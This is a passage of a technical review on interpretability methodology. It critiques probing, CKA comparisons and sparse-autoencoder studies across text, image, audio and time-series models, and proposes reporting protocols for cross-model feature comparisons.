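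Researchers can directly test whether a model uses a property by removing the property and measuring how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, which predicts missing words. It found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property affected word prediction.

A common way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, delete the probe's direction from every activation, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes do no better than chance. This can also remove part of other properties. If the direction for colour has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for brightness, deleting the colour direction removes 36% of the squared length of the brightness direction. Removing 20 directions also takes away 2.6% of the dimensions in an encoder of width 768, but only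 0.5% in one of width 4,096. The control should therefore remove the same number of random directions and the same amount of variance. Even if the removal has little effect, the model may still use the property by decoding it nonlinearly or recovering it from another position.

### Similar activations in different language models

Researchers can also compare activations without labels. The usual index is CKA, which researchers also use to match layers between models. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations on the same inputs, after subtracting the column averages:

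$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each activation is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. For longer activations, it measures how far the two models agree on which inputs are similar. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change it.

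A few large directions can dominate CKA. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 100, perhaps encoding the length of the prompt, and each also has 50 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. CKA is then 0.995, although the shared direction makes up only two thirds of the variance. Using few inputs also inflates CKA. For pure noise of width $d$ and $n$ inputs, it is about $d/(n+d)$, or 0.91 for 200 inputs and a width of 2,000.

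In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to compare language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at a "decision layer". The average CKA over 91 pairs of models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode inputs similarly but compute their answers differently, so interpretability findings about late reasoning circuits are unlikely to transfer between models.

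The evidence for this boundary is weak. The decision layer is the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly, which may not be where the model settles on an answer. Another of Usama and Chang's analyses gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a value of 0.875 is little more than the architecture alone can produce. Usama and Chang acknowledge that much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

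Usama and Chang also tested whether a probe for correctness transfers between models. The probe scored 66%, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They do not describe a map between activations of different lengths, so it is unclear how they applied one model's probe to another.

Removing the directions for correctness changed 1.5% of the answers to problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. There were only five such problems, so even with all 14 models this would be about one changed answer out of 70. On problems that at least ten models had solved, removing the directions changed 5.5% of the answers. These results suggest that the models make little use of information about correctness, but they don't show that shared features in general have little causal effect. A direction for correctness may track how easy a problem is, and a model could lose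 that information without changing its answer.

### Are attention heads comparable units?

Usama and Chang also set the output of individual attention heads to zero and recorded the largest share of answers that zeroing a single head changed. They report 43 to 63% for four models with standard multi-head attention and 20% for two with grouped-query attention. An attention head compares queries with keys to determine how much weight each value gets. In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values.

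Three of the four models in the multi-head group don't belong there. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), both Qwen models use grouped-query attention. *Gemma* (2024) reports that all heads in the 2-billion-parameter model share a single set of keys and values.

| Model | Group in the study | Query heads per layer | Sets of keys and values | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 12 | 2 | 63.3% |
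| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 32 | 32 | 46.7% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Multi-head | 8 | 1 | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Multi-head | 16 | 2 | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | 8 | 4 | 20.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B, the other model in the grouped-query group, also had a rate of 20%. With the right labels, the grouped-query models have rates from 20% to 63%, and the only standard multi-head model falls within that range, so the reported difference between the architectures disappears.

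Even with correct labels, a head would not be the same unit in each model. Gemma 2 2B has 8 heads per layer and SmolLM2 has 32, according to the figures in *SmolLM2* (2025), so one head is a larger share of a layer in Gemma 2 2B. *Gemma 2* (2024) also describes a step that rescales the output of each attention module, so removing one head increases the contribution of the others.

The maximum also tends to be higher in models with more heads. Three layers contain 24 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 96 in SmolLM2. If every head truly changed 10% of answers, the highest rate observed on this test's 30 problems would typically be about 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 27% for SmolLM2. A fairer test would remove the same share of each layer's attention output, group heads that share keys and values, and report the average effect alongside the maximum.

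### What a cross-model probe comparison must report

1. **The activations.** Give the layer, positions, pooling and width for each model, and use the same number of training examples. If the widths differ, repeat the comparison after projecting both sets of activations randomly to a common width. Keeping only the largest principal components can favour one model. DINOv3 needed 17 of them to capture 90% of the variance that the positions explained, and its untrained copies needed 55 to 59.
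2. **The floors.** Next to each accuracy, give the scores for the raw input, an untrained copy and labels shuffled within groups. Use the same type of probe throughout, but tune its penalty separately for each set of activations.
3. **The effort.** Report the online code length, or at least accuracy at several training sizes.
4. **The coding.** List every version of the labels that the researchers tried, including those that failed.
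5. **The split.** Keep all versions of a sentence, picture or speaker on the same side of the split between training and test data.
6. **The uncertainty.** Give an interval for the difference between the models after correction, and set an equivalence margin in advance if the claim is that they are equal.
7. **The use.** If the claim goes beyond decodability, report the effect of removing the property and the effect of the matched random removal in each model.

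## Testing sparse dictionary features across images and text

A researcher can use the label "dog" to train one probe on images and another on text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without labels, so the researcher first has to work out which image feature corresponds to which text feature. Even corresponding features may point in different directions in activation space, or respond more or less strongly to the same amount of the concept.

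These questions are easiest to study in models like CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Training moves the output vector (the embedding) of each image towards that of its caption. Image and text embeddings therefore share one space, so a single SAE can process both.

### The same feature

When researchers train one SAE on both image and text embeddings, a concept such as "sky" often activates one feature for photographs and a different feature for captions. This is called modality split. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured it on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs with human labels for the objects in them. For each of 65 categories with enough examples in both modalities, they found the feature that best separated images with the object from images without it, and independently the feature that best separated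 captions mentioning the object from other captions. In a shared SAE, these were the same feature for only 16 categories.

They also trained separate SAEs on images and captions and paired the features afterwards. For every image feature and text feature, they computed how strongly their activations correlate over image–caption pairs (their coactivation), then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This pairing, which they fitted on a different dataset, matched the best image feature to the best text feature for 29 of the 65 categories. Some of the other 36 may still have a shared representation. If the image SAE has separate features for puppies and greyhounds while the text SAE has one for "dog", a one-to-one pairing can match "dog" to only one of them.

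### The same direction

Lee and colleagues write the embedding of an image as $x$ and that of its caption as $y$, and assume that

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_i z_i \phi_i, \qquad y = \Psi z = \sum_i z_i \psi_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, which the image and its caption share. The unit vectors $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the concept's directions in the two modalities. Earlier work assumed that $\phi_i = \psi_i$.

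This is close to the factor model for questionnaires. The coordinates of the embedding are the items, $z_i$ is the level of the construct, and the entries of $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ are the loadings. If the two directions differ, images and text share the construct but metric invariance fails. Suppose the directions for "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.49, and the concept has a strength of 2 in both a photograph and its caption. A researcher who projects both embeddings onto the image direction gets 2 for the photograph and 0.98 for the caption, if no other concept interferes.

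For CLIP and three similar models, Lee and colleagues estimated the directions from the decoder columns of the separate SAEs. They measured cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). Even among pairs of features with a coactivation correlation of at least 0.8, the distances did not cluster near zero. The mean distance for the 65 labelled categories was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in such a space would be close to 90 degrees apart.

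Two SAEs also differ when only the random seed changes, so Lee and colleagues trained a second SAE in each modality as a control. They kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.6:

| Features compared | Mean cosine distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Two image SAEs | 0.168 | 34° |
| Two text SAEs | 0.170 | 34° |
| Image SAE and text SAE | 0.560 | 64° |
| The same, both features in the most stable 10% | 0.34 | 49° |
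| The same, both features in the most stable 5% | 0.27 | 43° |

The stable features are those that recur most closely across seeds. Their smaller distances suggest much of the 0.560 comes from imprecise estimates of the directions. But Lee and colleagues also argue that training may align frequent concepts more closely than rare ones. If frequent concepts give more stable features, the last two rows may cover concepts that really are better aligned.

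The control within each modality is also rather weak, because both image SAEs process identical images, whereas a caption leaves out much of what its photograph shows. MS-COCO has several captions for each photograph, so a fairer control would compare SAEs trained on different captions of the same photographs. The directions probably differ, since even 0.27 exceeds the distance that a new seed produces, but 0.511 probably overstates the difference.

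In CLIP, image and text embeddings also occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. Lee and colleagues prove that such a gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in the two modalities, but their proof assumes a model with no constant term. If $x = \Phi z + a$ and $y = \Phi z + b$ with $a \neq b$, the embeddings are separated even though every concept has the same direction in both modalities. The gap alone is therefore no evidence that the directions differ. The measured distances are better evidence, because the SAEs in the experiments have bias terms that can absorb a constant offset.

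### Why dictionaries split and merge concepts

Lee and colleagues derive modality split from the SAE's training objective. To simplify, they assume that the SAE activates one feature at a time and that concepts are so sparse that almost every embedding with any concept has just one. Suppose the image and text directions for "dog" are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity $\rho$ of 0.5.

**A large dictionary** can give each direction its own feature, which makes the reconstruction perfect. The best single feature for both modalities points halfway between the two directions and misses $(1-\rho)/2$, or 25%, of the squared length of each. Reconstruction error is therefore lowest when "dog" has two features. The same holds for every concept if the dictionary has at least twice as many features as there are concepts.

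A small dictionary has to use some features for more than one direction. Merging loses the least when the directions are at a small angle to each other, whatever they mean. If "wolf" in images lies 30 degrees from "dog" in images, a feature that merges them misses 6.7% of each, compared with 25% for merging "dog" across modalities. Training would then merge "dog" with "wolf" in images and keep separate features for "dog" in images and "dog" in text. Dead features can make a large dictionary behave like a small one.

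**Forced alignment** adds a term to the objective that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same features. For one such term with weight $\lambda$, Lee and colleagues prove that the best solution for a single concept stays the same until $\lambda$ exceeds $2(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.67 here. It then switches to the halfway direction, which has a 25% error.

On real CLIP embeddings, the separate SAEs had a reconstruction error of 0.089 and the shared SAE 0.090. A different alignment term, the group-sparse loss, raised the error to 0.105. Given a photograph, the separate SAEs with paired features ranked a correct caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the shared SAE and 7.1% for the group-sparse version. But the group-sparse version was slightly better at classifying ImageNet photographs (26.6% against 25.1%), and its lead was larger in a larger CLIP model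 (45.0% against 35.9%). Forcing features to agree can thus make them more useful for labelling images while making reconstruction less accurate. In simulations where the two directions coincided, a shared SAE also recovered them better than separate ones.

### Evidence for shared features

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found more agreement without training the SAEs for it. They trained a separate SAE on each of 30 representations from image, text and multimodal models. For each of 1,000 items sampled from MS-COCO, they found the ten nearest neighbours in one representation and counted how many were also among the ten nearest in another. The overlap was usually higher for the SAE codes than for the original embeddings, especially between images and text.

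They also paired features by coactivation, and the total agreement exceeded that of shuffled items by thousands of standard deviations. But with so many items, the shuffled scores barely vary, so this result rules out chance without showing that the agreement is strong. The increase in neighbour overlap may also have a simpler cause, because subtracting the average embedding raised the overlap for every pair of models even without an SAE. Centred embeddings are therefore the right baseline for SAE codes.

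These results are compatible with networks using different directions for the same concept, because two networks can each place the same photographs and captions close together whichever way their "dog" directions point. Bangachev and colleagues propose a model in which the list of concepts in an input is the same for every network, but the dictionary and the strength of each concept vary.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one dictionary on the image patches and text tokens inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another into regions, and added an image-only penalty that encourages each feature to stay within one region and cover all of it. They then used language models to describe what activated each feature in images and in text, and to judge whether the two descriptions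 matched.

| Layer | Features active in both modalities, ordinary → structured | Of these, consistent | Consistent as a share of all described features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Liao and colleagues emphasise the rise in the middle column, but many features stopped being multimodal, and the overall share of consistent features fell in three of the four layers. The penalty may simply have turned some inconsistent multimodal features into image features. About two thirds of the remaining multimodal features still had descriptions that didn't match, even though any consistency score above zero counted as a match. So a feature that activates in both modalities may not represent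 the same concept in both.

Another approach is to train features to be shared across models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single shared code for three image encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer). At each training step, they encoded one randomly chosen model's activations and reconstructed all three models' activations from that code. They found features for colours, textures and objects that all three models share, including some that separately trained SAEs had missed.

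Those extra features could be real ones that ordinary training misses, or they could arise only because the objective rewards shared features. As a control, training the same system with shuffled images, or with an untrained copy of one encoder, would help distinguish the two. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that such methods align concepts only by their index in the code, because every model keeps its own encoder and decoder. All three of Thasarathan and colleagues' models process images, so their results do not measure agreement between images and text.

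| Study | Basis for the match | Did training reward agreement? | What can differ despite a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Coactivation on pairs, then human labels | No | Direction and strength |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, then coactivation | No | Direction and strength |
| Liao and colleagues | One dictionary, then matching descriptions | Only indirectly, through the shared dictionary | Strength |
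| Thasarathan and colleagues | Same index in a shared code | Yes | Direction |

### The same scale

Coactivation cannot establish metric invariance, because a text feature that always activates half as strongly as its image counterpart still has a correlation of 1 with it. Lee and colleagues assume in their model that a photograph and its caption contain each concept at the same strength, but their matching procedure does not test this.

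Researchers more often compare scale by counting active features. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a toolkit for interpreting vision models, report 12 to 74 active features per token for SAEs on GPT-2, but more than 500 per image patch for SAEs on CLIP. They suggest that images may be denser in information than text, or that training recipes from language models suit images badly. A third possibility is that patches and tokens are not comparable units:

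| Unit | GPT-2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| One token or patch | 12–74 | 500 |
| One full input (1,024 tokens or 50 patches) | about 12,000–76,000 | 25,000 |
| One caption of 20 tokens or its photograph | 240–1,480 | 25,000 |

CLIP has 7 to 42 times as many active features per patch as GPT-2 has per token. Per full input, CLIP's total falls within GPT-2's range, but that comparison uses 1,024 tokens, the longest text GPT-2 accepts. A photograph has far more active features than a typical caption. These totals count a feature once for each position where it activates. None of the three units is correct for every purpose, so the claim has to include the unit.

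The number of active features also depends on how much of the activation the SAE reconstructs. Joseph and colleagues' layer 9 SAE for CLIP's image patches has 855 active features and explains 99% of the variance, while their layer 10 SAE has 89 and explains 72%. The training method also affects the count. For the summary token at the final layer, an SAE that keeps only the 64 largest entries explains 84% of the variance, while one trained with the standard sparsity penalty has 386 active features and explains only 65%. Fewer active features can therefore reflect a better training method. A fair comparison requires training SAEs at several sparsity levels in each modality and comparing the number of active features at equal reconstruction error.

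### When a reconstruction improves the model

Researchers who insert an SAE's reconstruction into the model usually score the result as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction gives 100%. Several of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs exceed this, because inserting the reconstruction lowers the model's loss. They suggest that the SAE removes noise.

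A model that classifies images by cosine similarity could improve in this way without recognising anything new. Suppose an embedding has a part of length 3 that points towards the correct class and a part of length 4 unrelated to any class. Its cosine similarity with the class is 3/5, or 0.6. If the reconstruction preserves the useful part but shrinks the unrelated part to 3, the similarity rises to 3/4.24, or 0.71. The model becomes more confident, which lowers its loss if the answer was already correct.

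The score also depends heavily on its denominator:

| SAE | Normal loss | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, summary token, final layer | 6.762 | 6.758 | 6.909 | 103.0% |
| CLIP, final MLP output | 6.762 | 6.759 | 6.768 | 135.8% |
| DINO, layer 7 | 1.885 | 1.869 | 7.169 | 100.3% |

DINO has the smallest excess over 100%, although its loss fell the most, by 0.016 compared with 0.004 and 0.003 in the two CLIP cases. Setting the output of CLIP's final MLP to zero raises the loss by only 0.006, so a tiny improvement there produces an excess of 35.8 percentage points.

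CLIP's normal loss is also suspiciously high, only 0.146 below the 6.908 that results from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This may be because the evaluation left out the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarities before computing probabilities. Whatever the cause, the scale of this loss is very different from DINO's.

A loss-recovered score of 103% indicates a deviation from the original model, just as 97% does. Even a score of 100% does not guarantee fidelity, because lower loss on some images can offset higher loss on others. A better check is to compare the model's outputs on each image with and without the reconstruction, and report how often the predicted class changes and how much the probabilities change. Any loss-recovered score should be reported with the raw losses.

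### Massive activations

Explained variance has a similar weakness. Some transformers produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly. If its share of the variance is $w_1$, then

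$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The image encoder DINOv2 had the same problem, with its SAEs missing 1.3% of the variance overall and 34.3% outside the dominant direction. Adding registers, extra tokens that take over the massive activations, reduced the dominant direction's share of the patch variance from 96% to about 4% and almost closed the gap between the share of variance missed overall and the share missed outside that direction.

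The size of the distortion varies between models. Suppose two SAEs each miss 30% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Gemma 2 9B, where that direction accounts for 70% of the variance, the SAE misses 9% of the total variance. In DINOv2, it misses only about 1%, so its reconstruction looks far better. The same effect may explain why Liao and colleagues report more than 99% explained variance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is built on a Qwen2.5 language model.

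Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance, which researchers usually measure as the damage from removing a feature. An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel. Removing one of the several breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so these features rank as highly important, but an SAE trained with another seed learns a different set. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. If a text model or an image model had this problem, a comparison of the features ranked most important in each would therefore find little agreement.

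To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected text models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, it works almost as well to rank only the features whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction is below 0.01. In DINOv2, subtracting the direction improved reconstruction only slightly, reducing the share of the remaining variance that the SAE missed from 34.3% to 33.3%.

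### Discovery scores and interventions

Researchers often find the features behind a behaviour by scoring how closely each feature's activation rises and falls with it, then steer or remove those features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether such scores predict the effects of interventions in four text models. They fitted a linear probe from each selected feature to the model's output. They then compared the probe's slope with the effect of a small push along the feature's direction, calculated from the model's gradient. The typical effect was 2.8 to 4.6% as large as the slope. For removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%.

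Suppose two activations always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, although changing the first alone has no effect. A probe can also miss a real effect because of where the feature activates. Guo and colleagues' probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no effect for a feature that activates only earlier in the prompt. In three of the four models, the probe missed the effect of about a third of the selected features, nearly always for this reason. Guo and colleagues counted each prediction of zero as a wrong sign.

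Both problems could easily differ between text and images. Grass and dogs occur together more reliably in photographs than in captions, and a probe on an image encoder's summary token misses features that activate only on patches. Equal discovery scores are therefore weak evidence of equal effects. The gradient predicts effects better, but only for small changes in activation. When Guo and colleagues raised features to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient's predictions failed for most of the features.

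Interventions also need a correction for reconstruction error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend an edit that keeps the part of the activation that the SAE cannot reconstruct:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $D$ contains the dictionary directions, $z$ is the original code and $z'$ the edited one. If the researcher inserts the edited reconstruction instead, the measured effect also includes the reconstruction error, which can lower the loss in one model and raise it in another.

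### A test protocol for features

1. **Check the activations first.** Report the share of variance along the first principal component in each model, and give reconstruction error with and without it. If one direction dominates, subtract it before training or exclude the features aligned with it from importance rankings.
2. **Train separate SAEs.** Use several seeds and sparsity levels in each modality, and compare SAEs with equal reconstruction error outside the dominant direction. State whether counts of active features are per token, per patch or per input.
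3. **Match on one dataset and test on another.** Pair features by coactivation, then check the pairs against human labels on new images and captions. Put shuffled image–caption pairs through the same matching as a null. Allow one feature to match several, at least as a second analysis.
4. **Compare directions only in a common space.** Report the angle between image and text features next to the angle between seeds within each modality. Models with separate activation spaces first need a learned map, with the checks on coverage and flexibility that any such map requires.
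5. **Test the scale by intervention.** Push image and text embeddings by the same series of small steps along their own feature directions, and measure how far each step moves them towards the same set of reference items. Equal slopes, within a margin set in advance, support metric invariance. Equal correlations do not.
6. **Confirm the effect.** Use the edit that preserves reconstruction error, random directions of the same length, and inputs that played no part in choosing the features. Compare the results with those of a direction that comes straight from labelled activations, to find out whether the SAE adds anything.
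7. **Give any shared dictionary its own controls.** Train it again on shuffled pairs and on an untrained copy of one model, and report its reconstruction error next to that of separate SAEs with the same total number of features.

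## Testing dictionary features on audio and time-series models

An SAE's dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation vector has entries. Researchers justify this size by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Most of the evidence for superposition comes from toy networks and language models. A model that forecasts electricity use may need far fewer features, but an SAE trained on it will still produce a long list. Researchers should therefore test for superposition in an audio or sensor model before they interpret the SAE's features.

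### More features than dimensions

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated type can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. The degree of superposition is the number of recoverable features per dimension.

Suppose a network stores two features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where both features are nonnegative and usually zero. A positive $h$ nearly always means $f_1$ is active, and a negative $h$ means $f_2$ is active. A decoder with a ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly, but a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

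Neurons that respond to several features don't by themselves show superposition. A network with 32 dimensions could store 32 features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features, but a dictionary of 32 directions would capture them all.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained network, so researchers judge a dictionary by indirect signs, such as how many of its features ever activate. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on the speech models Whisper and HuBERT and found at least twice as many active features as the activation vector had entries. They dropped a third model, the audio compressor EnCodec, because its SAE had only about as many active features as the vector had entries.

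### Two forecasting models

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for several signs of superposition in PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a time series into short segments and treats each one as a token. Yıldırım trained single-layer versions on eight standard datasets, with four forecast lengths each, and trained SAEs on the activations inside the feed-forward module (MLP). The SAE dictionaries had 0.5, 1 or 4 times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

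The forecast errors with the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% on average. If the activations contained many overlapping features, a larger dictionary should have preserved the forecasts better. Yıldırım concludes that a model can forecast competitively without superposition.

Counting active features would have led to the opposite conclusion. In 29 of the 32 settings, at most 7% of the largest dictionary's features were dead. Where the activation vector had 32 entries, about 120 features were active, so PatchTST would easily have passed the check that EnCodec failed. Yıldırım argues that the extra features improve the reconstruction without affecting the forecast, which makes the count a poor test by itself.

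The average of 0.214% also needs a ceiling for comparison, because no dictionary can matter much in a layer that contributes little. Yıldırım measured this by setting all the activations to zero. The last column applies the loss-recovered formula to those results:

| Dataset and forecast length | Rise in error with zeros | With the half-size dictionary | With the fourfold dictionary | Loss recovered, half-size → fourfold |
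|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 steps | 131.4% | 3.28% | 2.89% | 97.5% → 97.8% |
| Traffic, 336 steps | 12.3% | 2.99% | 1.23% | 76% → 90% |
| ETTh2, 336 steps | −0.9% | −0.94% | −0.93% | Not meaningful |

The results on Electricity best support Yıldırım's conclusion, because the layer matters a great deal there and a dictionary with half as many features as the layer has dimensions preserves nearly all of the layer's contribution. On Traffic, the larger dictionary recovers noticeably more. The sparsity penalty may explain this. The small dictionary averaged only 0.3 active features per segment, so at least 70% of segments had none. Yıldırım also tried weaker penalties, but reports only how many features were active, not how the forecasts changed.

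Yıldırım then amplified the ten most active features fivefold, which shifted the forecasts by 0.031 on average and by at most 0.061, in series scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The largest shift is almost a quarter of that model's usual error of 0.262, so it is not negligible. Amplification also tests whether features are important rather than whether they overlap, since a network could react strongly to each of ten features even if their directions were perpendicular.

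In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) seems to have found the opposite. Chronos-T5-Large turns each value of a series into one of 4,096 tokens and forecasts with a language-model architecture. Mishra trained SAEs at six points in the model and removed features one at a time at three of them. All 392 removals made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as confirmation that the features have a causal role.

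| | Chronos study | PatchTST study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 48 layers, 710 million parameters, pretrained on many kinds of series | One layer, 16 to 128 dimensions, trained separately for each setting |
| Activations | Residual stream, 1,024 entries | Feed-forward module, 32 to 256 entries |
| Active features per token | 64 | 0.3 to 10 on average |
| Intervention | Set one feature to zero | Multiply the top ten features by five |
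| Score | Rise in forecast error | Size of the change in the forecast |
| Run with an unedited reconstruction | Not reported | Reported |

The two results are compatible. Mishra used only one dictionary size and so did not test for superposition. The scores also measure different things, because a forecast can change without becoming less accurate.

To tell whether the contrast comes from the procedures or the models, a researcher could apply both procedures to both models. Both studies used ETT, a set of readings from electrical transformers, so both tests could use that data. Each effect should be measured as a change in the same error measure, divided by the change caused by replacing all the activations at that point with their average. If removing residual-stream features also damages PatchTST's forecasts, and amplifying feed-forward features barely affects Chronos, the contrast comes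 from the procedures. If Chronos is more sensitive under both procedures, the models differ, though the reason could be size rather than architecture.

### The cost of inserting the dictionary

Mishra measures error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast's range of possible values with the actual value, and a lower score is better.

| Encoder block | Single removals | Mean rise in CRPS | Median | Standard deviation | Maximum | CRPS as removals accumulate |
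|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 5.12 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 6.95 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| 23 (last) | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 2.07 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 0.03 | 2.44 | 3.59 → 3.58 |

In the last row, removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by almost exactly 2.37, but removing all 200 one after another changed it by only −0.01. If each feature contributed 2.37 by itself, removing all of them should have raised the CRPS far more.

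The likely explanation is that the 2.37 has little to do with the individual features. To remove a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction, then compared the result with the unmodified model. The measured rise therefore has two parts:

$$\text{ablated} - \text{original} = (\text{SAE} - \text{original}) + (\text{ablated} - \text{SAE}),$$

where "SAE" is the error with an unedited reconstruction. The bracket with "SAE − original" is the cost of inserting the SAE, which is the same for every feature. If it is about 2.37 and the features have almost no effect of their own, every removal looks harmful, the results hardly vary, and further removals change nothing. This is an inference from the published numbers, not a conclusion that Mishra draws. In terms of the factor model, the insertion cost is a shifted intercept.

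The cumulative test starts with one feature removed, at a CRPS of 3.59. Subtracting 2.37 gives about 1.2 for the unmodified model, so inserting the SAE would nearly triple the error. One more run with the unedited reconstruction would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the CRPS will also rise by about 2.37 in that run, and the effects of single features will scatter around zero once the researcher subtracts that increase.

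Mishra's results from the earlier blocks also need this baseline. Only about 390 features (4.8%) were active at block 5. Removing any inactive features among the 64 tested would have had no effect, yet all 64 removals raised the CRPS. A constant increase in CRPS can't explain the largest effects at blocks 5 and 11, or the steep rise as removals accumulated there. But those effects come from the smaller test, which gave a standard deviation of 2.07 at block 23, compared with 0.03 in the larger one. The larger test used four times as many series and twice as many forecast samples, which would not normally reduce noise by that much, so the two tests may differ in some other way. Repeating the larger test at blocks 5 and 11 would show which effects are real.

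The same baseline changes a result from *AudioSAE*. Whisper sometimes reports speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 SAE features that best predicted these false detections and shifted each one in the opposite direction:

| Recordings without speech | Whisper alone | With the SAE inserted | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN | 33% | 31% | 12% |
| FSD50K | 27% | 24% | 9% |
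| WHAM | 51% | 36% | 14% |

The reported reduction is 70%, from an average of 37% to 11%. With the SAE-only runs as the baseline, it is a little over 60%. Steering therefore accounts for most of the reduction, but on WHAM, inserting the SAE accounts for 15 of the 37 percentage points. Another table in the paper gives 51% for WHAM with the SAE inserted, so this figure needs checking. The word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

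A follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), found that the error added by inserting the SAE also depends on the language. In the small Whisper model, insertion raised the error rate from 22.0 to 30.4% on a set of Chinese recordings but only from 3.5 to 3.7% on clear English speech, probably because the SAE's training data contained no Chinese speech. Without a separate baseline for each language, steering would seem to harm recognition of Chinese more than it does. These baselines are averages over layers, so they can't simply be subtracted from the results for steering at the final layer.

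### Stability and erasure in speech models

The abstract of *AudioSAE* also reports that over 50% of features are stable across random seeds. Aparin and colleagues count two features as the same if the overlap between the frames that activate them (the Jaccard index) exceeds 0.5. These are the shares of HuBERT's 6,144 features with a match:

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
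|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| New seed, music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| New seed, other sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| HuBERT with Whisper, speech | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

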